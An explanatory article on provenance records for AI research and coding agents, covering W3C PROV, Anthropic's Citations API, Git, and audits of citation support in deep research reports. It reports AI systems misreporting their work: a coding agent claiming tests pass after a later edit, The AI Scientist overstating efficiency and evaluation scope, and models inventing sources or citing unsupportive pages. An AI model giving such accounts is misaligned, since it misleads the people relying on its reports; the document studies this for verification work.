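# Provenance for AI research and coding agents

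## What a provenance record connects

In computing, provenance is a record of the sources, requests, actions and checks behind an output. Scientists keep such records for datasets and programmers keep them for source code, so that a later reader can decide how far to trust the result and can find the fault when something is wrong. The subject has grown with AI agents, which are programs built around a large language model that work through a task in steps, choosing at each step whether to search the web, open a page, run code, edit a file or write an answer. Research agents produce reports with citations and coding agents change software, but both give the person who asked little information about how the finished work was produced. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that the part of checking an agent's report that takes the most effort is working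 out which passage supports which sentence, what the agent ignored and where the evidence conflicts.

### Two small tasks

Two invented tasks illustrate what a provenance record can trace. In the first, a transport officer asks a research agent whether a fare rise affected passenger numbers on a harbour ferry. The agent searches the web and opens a newspaper article about commuters giving up the ferry, then the operator's annual report, then a spreadsheet of monthly passenger counts. It runs a script that totals the passengers for the twelve months before the rise (1.25 million) and the twelve months after it (1.15 million). Its report contains the sentence "Passenger numbers fell by 8 per cent in the year after the fare rise." That sentence is a claim, which means a single checkable statement.

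In the other task, a programmer asks a coding agent to repair an export function that writes dates month-first for British customers. The agent edits `export.py`, adds a test and runs the project's tests, which pass. It then tidies a few more lines of `export.py`, saves its changes and reports, "Fixed the date order. All tests pass."

| What the run leaves | Ferry report | Date repair |
|---|---|---|
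| Request | The officer's question | The programmer's description of the fault |
| Sources read | Article, annual report, spreadsheet | `export.py` and the existing tests |
| Actions | Searches, page loads, one script | Edits and commands |
| Files changed | The script and the report | `export.py` and a test file |
| Tests run | None | One run, before the last edit |
| Final report | Two pages with citations | "Fixed the date order. All tests pass." |

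Most of this material is in the session log, the stored record of the agent's requests, replies, tool calls and their results. The sign-off is a work report, the agent's own account of what it did. A work report can contradict the log. In the date repair it nearly does, because the tests did pass, but the agent changed the file afterwards.

### Entities, activities and agents

*PROV-DM* (2013), a web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines a general vocabulary for provenance with three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a web page or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and uses, changes or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity, and can be a person, an organisation or running software. An agent that delegates work to another keeps some responsibility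 for the outcome.

In W3C's notation, the heart of the ferry task looks like this:

```
used(calculate, passenger_counts)
wasGeneratedBy(percentage, calculate)
used(write, percentage)
used(write, annual_report)
used(write, article)
wasGeneratedBy(report, write)
wasDerivedFrom(report, percentage)
wasAssociatedWith(write, research_agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(research_agent, officer)
```

The top line means that the activity "calculate" used the spreadsheet of counts, and the line below it means that this activity produced the percentage. In a diagram, each line becomes an arrow from the later thing to the earlier one. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) explains this convention with worked examples. A reader can follow the arrows from the report back to the spreadsheet.

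The date repair needs three entities for one file, because each version of `export.py` has different contents:

```
used(repair, request)
used(repair, export_v1)
wasGeneratedBy(export_v2, repair)
used(test_run, export_v2)
wasGeneratedBy(test_result, test_run)
used(tidy, export_v2)
wasGeneratedBy(export_v3, tidy)
wasAssociatedWith(repair, coding_agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(coding_agent, programmer)
```

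No line connects the test result to `export_v3`, the version the programmer receives. A chronological log contains the same facts, but a reader has to notice the order of events and work out what it implies.

Under W3C's PROV standard, when an activity uses one entity and produces another, the product need not derive from the entity used. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour and never puts it on the canvas. Derivation requires use followed by production, but the entity used must also influence the product, and the standard doesn't specify how to establish that influence. This limit is important for agents because a research agent may load thirty pages and draw on only four.

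### Influence and support

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, builds on PROV and separates execution provenance from evidence tracing, which a single log tends to mix. Execution provenance is a graph of the whole run: the documents, tool outputs, claims and messages, the steps that handled them, and the relations between them. It covers what happened and what influenced the result. Evidence tracing is a narrower view of the same graph that keeps only the links that bear on whether a claim has support.

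The survey's graph has nine relations, divided into four groups by the kind of check that determines whether a relation holds.

| Group | Relations | How someone establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Support, contradict, invalidate | Read both contents and judge |
| Derivation | Derive | Ask whether one content is a reworking of the other |
| Causal dependence | Trigger, depend on | Remove or alter the earlier item and run the step again |
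| Procedure | Use, generate, update | Read the log |

PROV has the use, generation and derivation relations needed for the survey, and weaker forms of four other relations. It has no counterpart for "support" or "contradict", because PROV relations describe how things came about and never compare the content of two texts.

The ferry task shows why the groups must stay separate. Suppose the agent started its twelve months in January because the newspaper article mentioned that fares rose then. The article came back from a tool call, and without it the agent might have compared different periods, so the calculation depends on the article. But nobody could confirm an 8 per cent fall by reading it. Wang and colleagues regard it as common for a tool output to influence a decision without justifying the claim. They also give the example of a false item in an agent's long-term memory, which can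 trigger an action without supporting anything. Conversely, a passage can support a claim even if no agent ever opened it.

Neither view is enough on its own. Two runs that reach the same claims from the same sources by different routes look identical in the evidence view, so an investigator who wants to know why the agent sent an email or deleted a file needs the full graph. But a complete log of actions doesn't by itself help the reader of a report judge its claims. Rasheed and colleagues recount an example from an evaluation of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for running and writing up machine-learning experiments. The task was to reduce the computation used in training while keeping accuracy. The system ran the experiment and measured the results, and both accuracy and computation increased. The manuscript still claimed improved training efficiency, mainly on the evidence of accuracy,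 which didn't support that claim.

How far a link can be trusted also depends on where it comes from. The survey calls a link "instrumented" when the software running the agent emitted it, "inferred" when a person or a model judged it afterwards, and "declared" when the agent itself asserted it. A citation in a report is a declared link. It can fail because the agent cites a source that does not support the claim or omits one that does.

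More detailed logging will not produce support links, because logs do not contain judgements about meaning. Wang and colleagues would keep logging individual steps and spend the remaining budget on the ability to rerun a step with one input removed and on a written procedure for judging support. That procedure has to fix in advance how strongly a passage must back a claim before the link counts, or two careful judges will disagree for reasons unrelated to the evidence. This seems right for audits of reports, though it shifts spending from storage to human or model judgement, which costs more.

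### Questions for a claim and for a code change

An evidence link is a recorded connection between a claim and the passage, computation or test result offered to support it. A useful link lets a stranger answer four questions about a cited source.

1. Does the source exist?
2. Is it the version the agent used?
3. Does it contain the supporting passage, meaning the exact stretch of text from which a reader can confirm the claim?
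4. Does that passage support the claim?

The order of the questions matters because a failure at any point makes the later ones irrelevant. If a program has a saved copy of the source and a precise pointer into it, such as the character positions that Anthropic's Citations API returns, it can check everything except whether the passage supports the claim, which a reader has to judge. The passenger counts support the claim that numbers fell by 8 per cent, but not that the fare rise caused the fall, though the same citation would look equally credible after either claim. When the evidence is a computation, the script and its input replace the source, and the questions stay much the same.

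The question about versions is the easiest to overlook. An example in W3C's primer illustrates the problem, perhaps unintentionally. A blogger quotes a sentence from a newspaper article and links the quotation to the article's general web address. The newspaper later corrects the article and redirects that address to the new version. The link still works, but the page it opens may no longer contain the quoted sentence.

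For a code change, the record should similarly show who asked for it, what changed, what the agent ran to check it, and on which version. Git, the version-control system most software projects use, records some of this, and its terms are common in discussions of coding agents.

A commit is a saved state of a project, with a message, an author and a pointer to the commit before it. Git's glossary explains that Git stores these states and not the changes between them. A diff is the line-by-line comparison of two states, and it is what a reviewer normally reads. A hash is a short code computed from content, usually 40 characters long in Git. Git uses hashes as names for everything it stores, so altered content gets a different name and, in the glossary's words, "an object can not be changed". A trailer is a labelled line at the end of a commit message that software can read. Git's manual gives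 the example of "Signed-off-by" followed by a name and email address. Anyone who writes the message can write the trailer, so it is a declared link in the survey's sense. A pull request is a proposal on a hosting site such as GitHub to merge a group of commits into a project, usually with a description, the diff, reviewers' comments and the results of automatic tests.

Git records what changed very well, but it doesn't record test runs and has no built-in place for the conversation that led to a change. Copilot, Entire and Agent Trace try to fill the second gap by linking code to the request behind it. For the date repair, a program could compute the hash of `export.py` when the tests ran and again at the commit. The hashes would differ, so the program could mark the test result as stale, meaning that it belongs to an earlier version of the file. The AI Scientist produced a less clear-cut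 mismatch. According to Rasheed and colleagues, one of its plans called for cross-validation, a method that splits the data into *k* parts and tests on each in turn, with several values of *k*. Later revisions of the code in effect tested only one value, but the write-up still described the broader evaluation.

It can be hard to identify who asked for a piece of work, because an agent may act for a person or for another agent that acts for a person. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) describe credentials that trace an agent's authority back to a person or organisation with legal standing, but they found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several delegations. They also report that 45.6 per cent of organisations run agents on shared access keys. When several agents share a key, the key alone doesn't show which of them made a change.

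### Audit and correction

An audit is a later check, by someone other than the agent, of whether claims and changes have the support they are said to have. Correction means finding a wrong claim or change and repairing both it and whatever depended on it. An audit follows the record back from a claim or change to its support, while correction follows it forward from the error to whatever needs repair.

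Betty, the blogger in W3C's primer, does both. She suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She follows the provenance record backwards and finds that Derek, a company's analyst, made the chart from regional totals, which came from a government dataset. Derek's steps look sound, but the dataset lacks figures for one postal area. So far she has only done an audit, which requires only backward links.

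The agency then issues a revised dataset, Derek makes a new chart from it, and the newspaper publishes a new version of the article. The corrected chart appears about a month after the faulty one. The correction reaches the newspaper because Derek happens to notice the new dataset. The agency's records would not have led anyone to him, since each party describes what it used and cannot know who will use its work later. To find everything that relied on the bad data, somebody would have to gather all the parties' records and follow the links in reverse, from each source to the work that used it. The story never mentions a correction to Betty's earlier blog post, which quotes the uncorrected article.

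The same thing can happen to the ferry report. Suppose the operator discovers that it left 50,000 passengers out of one month's count after the fare rise. The second year's total becomes 1.2 million, and the fall changes from 8 per cent to 4. The percentage needs recalculating. The sentence that states it needs revising, as do any summary that calls the fall sharp and any later report, by a person or a machine, that took the 8 per cent from this one. Claims that rest only on the annual report can stay as they are.

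Deciding how far to follow the links is difficult. The agent had the percentage in its context while writing the whole report, so a search along every "use" link would flag every sentence. A search along only "derive" links would find the sentence that states the percentage but could miss a recommendation to cut evening sailings that the agent made because of it. Wang and colleagues partly address this with candidate links. A candidate link records that content from a source could have reached a claim through the steps of the run, but that nobody has yet judged whether the content supports the claim. They also advise keeping a discredited item in the record and marking it as invalid from a given time. Deleting it would remove the evidence of what went wrong.

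Code has the same problem. If the date repair turns out to be faulty, undoing the commit restores the file, but it doesn't correct the spreadsheets that customers have already exported or later commits that assumed the new date order.

### What the survey found missing

Wang and colleagues surveyed 25 benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare systems, and found none that tests the whole chain from evidence and tool outputs through memory and intermediate claims to final answers, outside effects and repair. Citation benchmarks label whether a source supports a claim, security benchmarks label whether untrusted content influenced an action, and debugging benchmarks label the step where a run went wrong. None of the 25 scores a repair, and the closest score related tasks, such as locating a failure or blocking an unsafe action beforehand. They argue that the field lacks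 runs with labelled relations that other researchers can replay, and that more tasks of the present kind would not help.

The finding covers a hand-picked literature. The survey began with fifteen works and followed citations to reach a total of 71, including 17 unrefereed preprints. Its authors coded the works without an independent second coder, and they state that something absent from their tables may still exist. But they published the rule behind each rating, so one counterexample would overturn a rating of "absent".

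The survey also found that none of the agent-tracing systems it compared reports protection against later tampering with logs, such as signatures. Whoever operates the agent could edit, cut or reorder the log. This hardly matters for debugging, where the person reading the log is the person who made it, but an outside auditor has to trust the party being audited. Git partly solves this problem because each commit's hash depends on the one before it. Changing an old commit alters every later hash, so anyone who kept a copy of a later hash can detect the change. A session log could work similarly, and the survey suggests that committing to the structure of a run, its steps and their order, might expose deletions without revealing private contents. However, the material withheld for privacy may be exactly what the auditor needs to check. Signatures also don't detect the agent's own mistakes,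 such as attaching the wrong passage to a claim, because they only show whether the log was changed later.

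## Anthropic's Citations API: pointing a sentence to its passage

A reader checking whether an agent attached the right passage to a claim first has to find the passage, and a bare web address gives little help. In January 2025, Anthropic added a more precise kind of link, called Citations, to the API that other programs use to send requests to its Claude models. When the feature is on, Claude's answer includes the sentences it cites and their positions in the source document.

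### From document to pointer

A developer's program sends Claude a question and one or more documents. According to Anthropic's *Citations* documentation, the API divides plain text and PDFs into sentences before the model reads them. A sentence is the smallest unit the model can cite, though one citation can cover several consecutive sentences. Lists and transcripts don't divide well into sentences, so a developer can supply them as custom blocks, which the API doesn't divide further.

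The model answers in blocks of text, and each block can carry a list of citations. The model produces each citation in a fixed format, and Anthropic's software converts it into a location and copies out the text found there, so the model doesn't have to retype the quotation. Developers had tried to build this themselves. In *Anthropic's new Citations API*, Willison (2025) traces the idea to what Matt Yeung described in April 2024 as "Deterministic Quoting", a pattern in which software copies the quotation so that the model can't alter it.

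Suppose the ferry operator's annual report consisted of three sentences:

```
Fares rose in January. The ferry lost 100,000 passengers. A new bridge opened in March.
```

The API would divide it like this, counting characters from 0 and including the space after each full stop:

| Sentence | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Fares rose in January. | 0 | 23 |
| The ferry lost 100,000 passengers. | 23 | 58 |
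| A new bridge opened in March. | 58 | 87 |

The end position is the first character outside the sentence, so each sentence starts at the number where the previous one ends. If the officer asks what the fare rise did, part of the answer might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "text",
  "text": "The fare rise cost the ferry 100,000 passengers.",
  "citations": [{
    "type": "char_location",
    "cited_text": "Fares rose in January. The ferry lost 100,000 passengers. ",
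    "document_index": 0,
    "document_title": "Annual report",
    "start_char_index": 0,
    "end_char_index": 58
  }]
}
```

The `text` field holds Claude's sentence, and `cited_text` holds the quotation. The document index is the document's position in the list that the developer sent, counting from 0. For a PDF, the record gives page numbers instead of character positions. For text that the developer has already split into blocks, it gives block numbers.

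Quotations from a PDF are exact copies of the text that software extracted from the file, and that text can differ from the printed page. In an example notebook from Anthropic, some hyphens at line ends came out as control characters, so a reader who searched the original PDF for the quotation might not find it. Claude also can't cite images, so it can't cite scanned pages that have no extractable text.

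### What the pointer guarantees

The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Citations* guarantees "valid pointers to the provided documents". A program can confirm this for the ferry record by comparing characters 0 to 58 of the annual report with the quotation. The guarantee rules out invented sources and altered quotations. Anthropic (2025) quotes Endex, which makes software for financial firms, as saying the feature cut "source hallucinations and formatting issues" from 10 per cent to zero.

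The ferry record passes the check, but its claim is unsupported because the passage gives no cause for the loss. The bridge may be the better explanation, but Claude left it out. The record doesn't show this omission because it lists only what the model cited. The annual report may also be wrong. Anthropic's sample request attaches the note "This is a trustworthy document" to its text, and the API passes such notes to the model without checking them.

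Willison's first test produced a milder case. He gave Claude his own review of AI in 2024, and Claude wrote that 18 organisations had models ranking above the original GPT-4, citing characters 288 to 531. In the quoted passage, Willison specifies that the ranking is the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, but Claude left this out. A reader can spot the difference in seconds when the quotation is beside the sentence.

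The API doesn't guarantee a citation for every claim, so Anthropic advises developers who extract data from documents to check that each value has at least one. When a sentence has none, the reader can't tell whether it came from the documents or from the model's training.

### Earlier systems and the attribution standard

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to browse the web with text commands. One command saved an extract from the current page, along with the page's title and domain, but only if the words appeared on that page. When browsing ended, the model wrote its answer from the question and the saved extracts. The extracts were mainly for human raters, who could check an answer against a quotation far more easily than research the question themselves. But the model was also trained on the raters' preferences. The paper acknowledges that this rewarded it for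 picking quotations that raters would find convincing, even when the quotations misrepresented the wider evidence.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) introduced GopherCite, a model that wrote a claim, a document title and a quotation as one string. While the model wrote the quotation, the software allowed only words that matched the retrieved page. Without that constraint, the largest model quoted perfectly only about 75 per cent of the time.

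GopherCite also showed that a quotation can support a false answer. Menick and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters found 59 per cent of its answers plausible and supported by the quotation, but only 22 per cent true. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. A true answer would have been hard to support, because there may be no page stating that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings.

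*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Google, supplied the definition of support that such work needed, called Attributable to Identified Sources. A sentence *s*, read as of a given time, is attributable to a set of passages *P* if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to *P*, *s*". Claude's sentence about the ferry would fail this test. The sentence must also make sense on its own, so "He was 25 years old" is first read as "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A passage that gives his birth date and the album's release date supports that sentence, because his age can be found by subtracting one date from the other. The standard deliberately does not assess whether the source is reliable.

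Research agents that may draw on hundreds of pages have replaced WebGPT and GopherCite as products, and developers can now get exact quotations from an API without training a model to produce them. Evaluators also now use language models for much of the rating. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models using model judges calibrated against human review. It found that links usually worked, but support for the specific facts was much weaker. The judges apply essentially the same test as Rashkin and colleagues did.

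### Citing during, after or before writing

The Citations API attaches evidence as the model writes, so the text and its pointers arrive in one response. This is efficient, but *C$^2$-Cite* (2026) points out that such systems usually depend on the model to format citations correctly. Anthropic's software reduces the risk of formatting errors by handling the format itself.

A system can also write the whole text first and look for evidence afterwards. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) describes an early method, RARR, which searches for sources for a finished text and edits whatever they don't support, while keeping as much of the original as possible. RARR works on text from any model. But a search based on a finished sentence tends to return passages that resemble it, so a search for "the ferry lost passengers after the fare rise" may never return a passage about the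 bridge.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing during writing with citing afterwards on four datasets. The table shows the results for two of them, ALCE (open-ended questions) and FEVER (claims to verify). Coverage is the share of the reference citations that appear in the answer, and correctness combines precision and recall.

| Dataset | Citing during writing | Citing afterwards |
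|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 37% coverage, 21% correctness | 75% coverage, 42% correctness |
| FEVER | 27% coverage, 94% correctness | 74% coverage, 75% correctness |

Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after writing for most high-stakes work, and during writing where precision matters most. The evidence for this is thin, because nearly all the methods ran on one small 8-billion-parameter model and differed in more than timing. It is also puzzling that the paper defines recall and coverage in almost the same words. They must count different things, because a system with 27 per cent recall could not score above 43 per cent on correctness. The evidence is stronger that retrieval (finding relevant documents and giving them to the model) mattered more than timing. For systems that cite during writing, retrieval raised correctness on FEVER from 27 to 77 per cent.

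The remaining option is to choose the passage before writing the sentence, so that the claim is linked to its evidence from the start. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), the model selects useful stretches of source text, groups those that belong in the same sentence, and then writes one sentence from each group. *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) applies a looser version to long reports. Its instructions require the agent to match evidence to the chapters of an outline before writing the chapters, to admit when evidence is missing, and to record conflicts between sources. The ferry report lacked a record of conflicts, though prompting an agent to keep one doesn't ensure that it will notice a conflict.

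The order of work matters because a model may already have an answer, right or wrong, and then cite any passage that agrees. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers from memory, and cites a document that happens to confirm the answer. The citation is correct but unfaithful, meaning that the answer did not depend on the document. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They also found that three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers were no more faithful than the model they started from.

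An unfaithful citation doesn't harm a reader who only wants to check that Berlin is the capital, but it misleads anyone who later has to correct the report. If a publisher withdraws the cited document, a search for claims that depend on it will wrongly flag the answer, and the answer's real origin will remain unrecorded. For reports that someone will have to maintain, it therefore seems better by default to choose the passage first, then check separately that each sentence stays within its passage. Saxena and colleagues did not test that order, so it is unclear how much it would reduce coverage.

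### Keeping the link usable

The developer has to store the source document, because a record returned by the API is useless without it. "Document 0, characters 0 to 58" can't be matched to a passage once the request is gone, and for customers with a zero-retention agreement, Anthropic keeps no copy after sending the response.

Anthropic's tools supply most of what is needed. A citation described in Anthropic's *Search results* carries the source's address and title along with the quotation. The tool described in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* returns a page's address, its extracted text and the time of retrieval. A durable evidence link would keep these items:

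| Stored item | Use |
|---|---|
| Quotation | Judging support, and finding the passage again if it moves |
| Start and end positions | Finding the passage and its surroundings in the saved text |
| Copy of the extracted text | Seeing what the agent had available, including what it did not cite |
| Hash of that copy | Detecting later changes to the copy |
| Retrieval date | Placing the copy in time, and interpreting phrases such as "last year" |

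A hash takes almost no space and can confirm that a copy from someone else's archive is the right one, but it can't restore a lost page. It reveals tampering only if whoever alters the copy can't also replace the hash. Anthropic warns that its fetch tool sometimes returns a cached page older than the live one, so the retrieval date is weaker evidence than the copy. A newer version of the tool lets Claude filter a page with code before reading it, in which case an auditor would want both the full page and the part the model read.

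Suppose the operator corrects its annual report online to read "The ferry lost 50,000 passengers." A reader who has only the web address sees half the loss the agent reported and may conclude that the agent misread the page. The old character positions no longer match the sentence, which is one character shorter, so characters 0 to 58 now end with a stray "A" from the sentence about the bridge. The saved quotation shows that the wording has changed, and the dated copy shows that the agent reported the figure correctly at the time. The claim still needs correcting, but the error came from the operator's original count.

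The documentation for the Citations API has changed in the same way. An early copy lists three supported models, while the current page, at a different address, lists all active models. The early copy also contains a sample record that gives the range 0 to 20 for "The grass is green.", which is only 19 characters long. Anthropic has since added the missing space to the quotation. Anyone who cited the old page for either detail and kept only the address would now appear to have made a mistake.

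## Audits of deep research reports: do the cited pages support the claims?

A saved page and an exact pointer make a citation easy to check, but few readers will check a hundred of them in one report. Several research groups have automated the checking. Their audits cover deep research agents, which write long reports, and most measure how often a cited page supports the sentence that cites it.

### From report to verdict

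An audit usually has four steps:

1. A program splits the report into claims.
2. It pairs each claim with the citations that belong to it.
3. It fetches the text of each cited page.
4. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the page supports the claim.

Small choices in these steps can change the score. Suppose the ferry report reads "Fares rose in January. Passenger numbers fell by 8 per cent", with a single citation at the end. Onweller and colleagues' program applies such a citation to every uncited sentence before it in the passage, because models often use one citation for several sentences. It would check both claims against the page. A program that applied the citation only to the last sentence would not check the claim about fares.

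The fact check by Onweller and colleagues gives a claim zero if the page contradicts it, omits it or leaves the judge uncertain, so a failed claim isn't necessarily false. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for comparing research reports, gives its judge five labels for a citation: supported, partial, contradicted, insufficient material and not cited. A page that won't load doesn't count as a contradiction. The judge also decides separately whether the claim is true, using any available source, but those extra sources can't make up for a bad citation. Separate verdicts make a report easier to repair, because a true claim with the wrong citation needs only a new citation.

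### Dead and invented links

A cited page has to exist before anyone can check whether it supports a claim. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested about 23,000 web addresses cited by ten models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. When an address failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had no copy, they classed the address as hallucinated, meaning the model had probably invented it.

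Depending on the model, 5.4 to 18.5 per cent of the cited web addresses failed, and 3.0 to 13.3 per cent had no archived copy. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rate on both measures and cited 113 addresses per question. For OpenAI's Deep Research, 10.1 per cent of addresses failed, but most of the dead links had once led to a real page. For four of OpenAI's simpler search models, none of the dead addresses had an archived copy, which suggests that those models made up addresses instead of copying them from search results. On a different set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate varied by subject, from 4 per cent in mathematics to 17 per cent in healthcare and medicine.

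The archive test counts a real page as invented if the page disappeared before the archive copied it, so gaps in the archive raise the estimated rate of invention. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, partly because they left out pages that block automated visitors. But when they opened such pages in a real browser, 99.7 per cent were live, so leaving them out can't have hidden many invented pages.

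To correct bad links, Rao and colleagues released urlhealth, an 83-line Python tool that runs the same two tests. They let three models call it while answering 435 questions and revise their citations over several rounds.

| Model | Failed links without the tool | Failed links with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

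The tool could not classify 10 to 20 per cent of the addresses, often because of paywalls or blocks on automated visitors. It also needs a capable model to use it. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5 per cent of its final links still failed.

Replacing an invented address with a live link doesn't necessarily make the claim better supported. If the agent wrote the claim from memory, linking to a real page on the same subject removes the clearest sign that the claim never had a source. The study did not test whether the new links supported the claims. It would be safer to treat an invented address as a reason to recheck the whole sentence.

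### Working links, unsupported facts

In an audit published in May 2026, Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models research questions from two benchmarks and applied three checks to each citation. "Link Works" tests whether the address returns readable content. The other two checks use a model as the judge. "Relevant Content" tests whether the page covers the same subject as the claim, and "Fact Check" tests whether the page supports the claim's specific facts, such as numbers and dates.

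| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
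| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, links worked at least 94 per cent of the time and more than 80 per cent of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the facts cited to them. A reader who clicks a link and skims the page will therefore usually be reassured, even when the page doesn't contain the cited fact. Newer versions weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

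Onweller and colleagues describe a pool of 130 questions, but their results may come from smaller samples. Some of the success rates they report, such as 83.3 per cent, are impossible with 130 questions but possible with 30. The three open models (Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B) often produced no valid citations. Pixtral Large succeeded on only 17 per cent of questions, so its score for factual support is probably based on only a few reports.

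Onweller and colleagues also tested whether more research improves citations. They limited two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls, which are individual searches and page visits. The table shows how often the cited page supported the facts.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
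| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper reports an average fall of about 42 per cent. This is the mean of two falls in percentage points, 62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6, and it describes neither model well. More than half of GPT-5.4's fall came between 2 and 10 calls. The starting scores may be based on few citations, since an agent limited to two calls can't cite many pages. For example, 11 supported citations out of 14 would give 78.6 per cent.

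Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, in which models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine. The scoring method could also explain part of the fall, because the program checks each claim against one page at a time. A sentence that takes one fact from each of two pages fails against both, and an agent that has found more pages can write more such sentences. Checking each claim against all its cited pages together, as *CompareDR* allows, would show how much of the fall remains.

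### DeepTRACE's two matrices

An audit that opens only the cited page can't tell whether the right source was elsewhere in the agent's list. Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, solve this by comparing every statement in an answer with every source the system lists. The results go into two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. The citation matrix records which sources a statement cites, and the factual support matrix records which sources support it. Here are both grids combined for a short version of the ferry report:

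| Statement | Article | Annual report | Spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fares rose in January. | Cited, supports | Supports | |
| Passenger numbers fell by 8 per cent. | | Cited | Supports |
| The fare rise caused the fall. | Cited | | |
| A new bridge opened in March. | Supports | Cited, supports | |

The claim about the 8 per cent fall and the claim about its cause both fail an ordinary citation check. The grids show that the percentage only needs a citation to the spreadsheet, but that no listed source supports the causal claim.

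DeepTRACE calculates eight measures, five of them from these grids:

| Measure | What it counts | Ferry report |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | Whether an answer to a debate question gives only one side | Not a debate question |
| Overconfident answer | Whether a one-sided answer also has the highest confidence score, 5 out of 5 | Not a debate question |
| Relevant statements | Share of statements that help answer the question | 4/4 |
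| Uncited sources | Share of listed sources that the text never cites | 1/3 |
| Unsupported statements | Share of relevant statements that no listed source supports | 1/4 |
| Source necessity | Fewest sources that could support all the supported statements, as a share of those listed | 2/3 |
| Citation accuracy | Share of citations whose source supports the statement | 2/4 |
| Citation thoroughness | Accurate citations as a share of all the supporting pairs in the grid | 2/5 |

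Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked public search and research products 303 questions, of which 168 were debate questions and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The results are as of 27 August 2025.

| System | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
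| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |
| YouChat ARI | 39.3% | 96.8% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 31.4% | 17.9% | 58.9% |

The paper summarises citation accuracy as 40 to 80 per cent across systems, which leaves out GPT-5 with ordinary web search.

Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's answers had about six citations on average, of which three or four were accurate, yet the sources it listed supported only one in forty of its relevant statements. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. For GPT-5 Deep Research, three different measures come to exactly 87.5 per cent. The paper's text also gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3 per cent, ten points lower than the figure in the table.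 The systems probably do differ widely, but no single figure is very reliable.

The judge adds more uncertainty. It made about 80,000 support decisions. On a sample of 100, its verdicts correlated at 0.62 with those of human annotators, which the paper calls moderate agreement. The audit also left out the roughly 15 per cent of pages its software couldn't read.

### Overstatement in late-2026 systems

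Newer models are much better at attaching evidence to their claims. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured how often models backed clinical claims with word-for-word quotations from their sources. By its strictest count, GPT-4.1 mini did so for 34 per cent of claims, Claude Opus 5 for 98 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash for all of them. Models are still less reliable at citing sources that support their claims, even in short answers. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which one claim in nine had no support in the cited sources.

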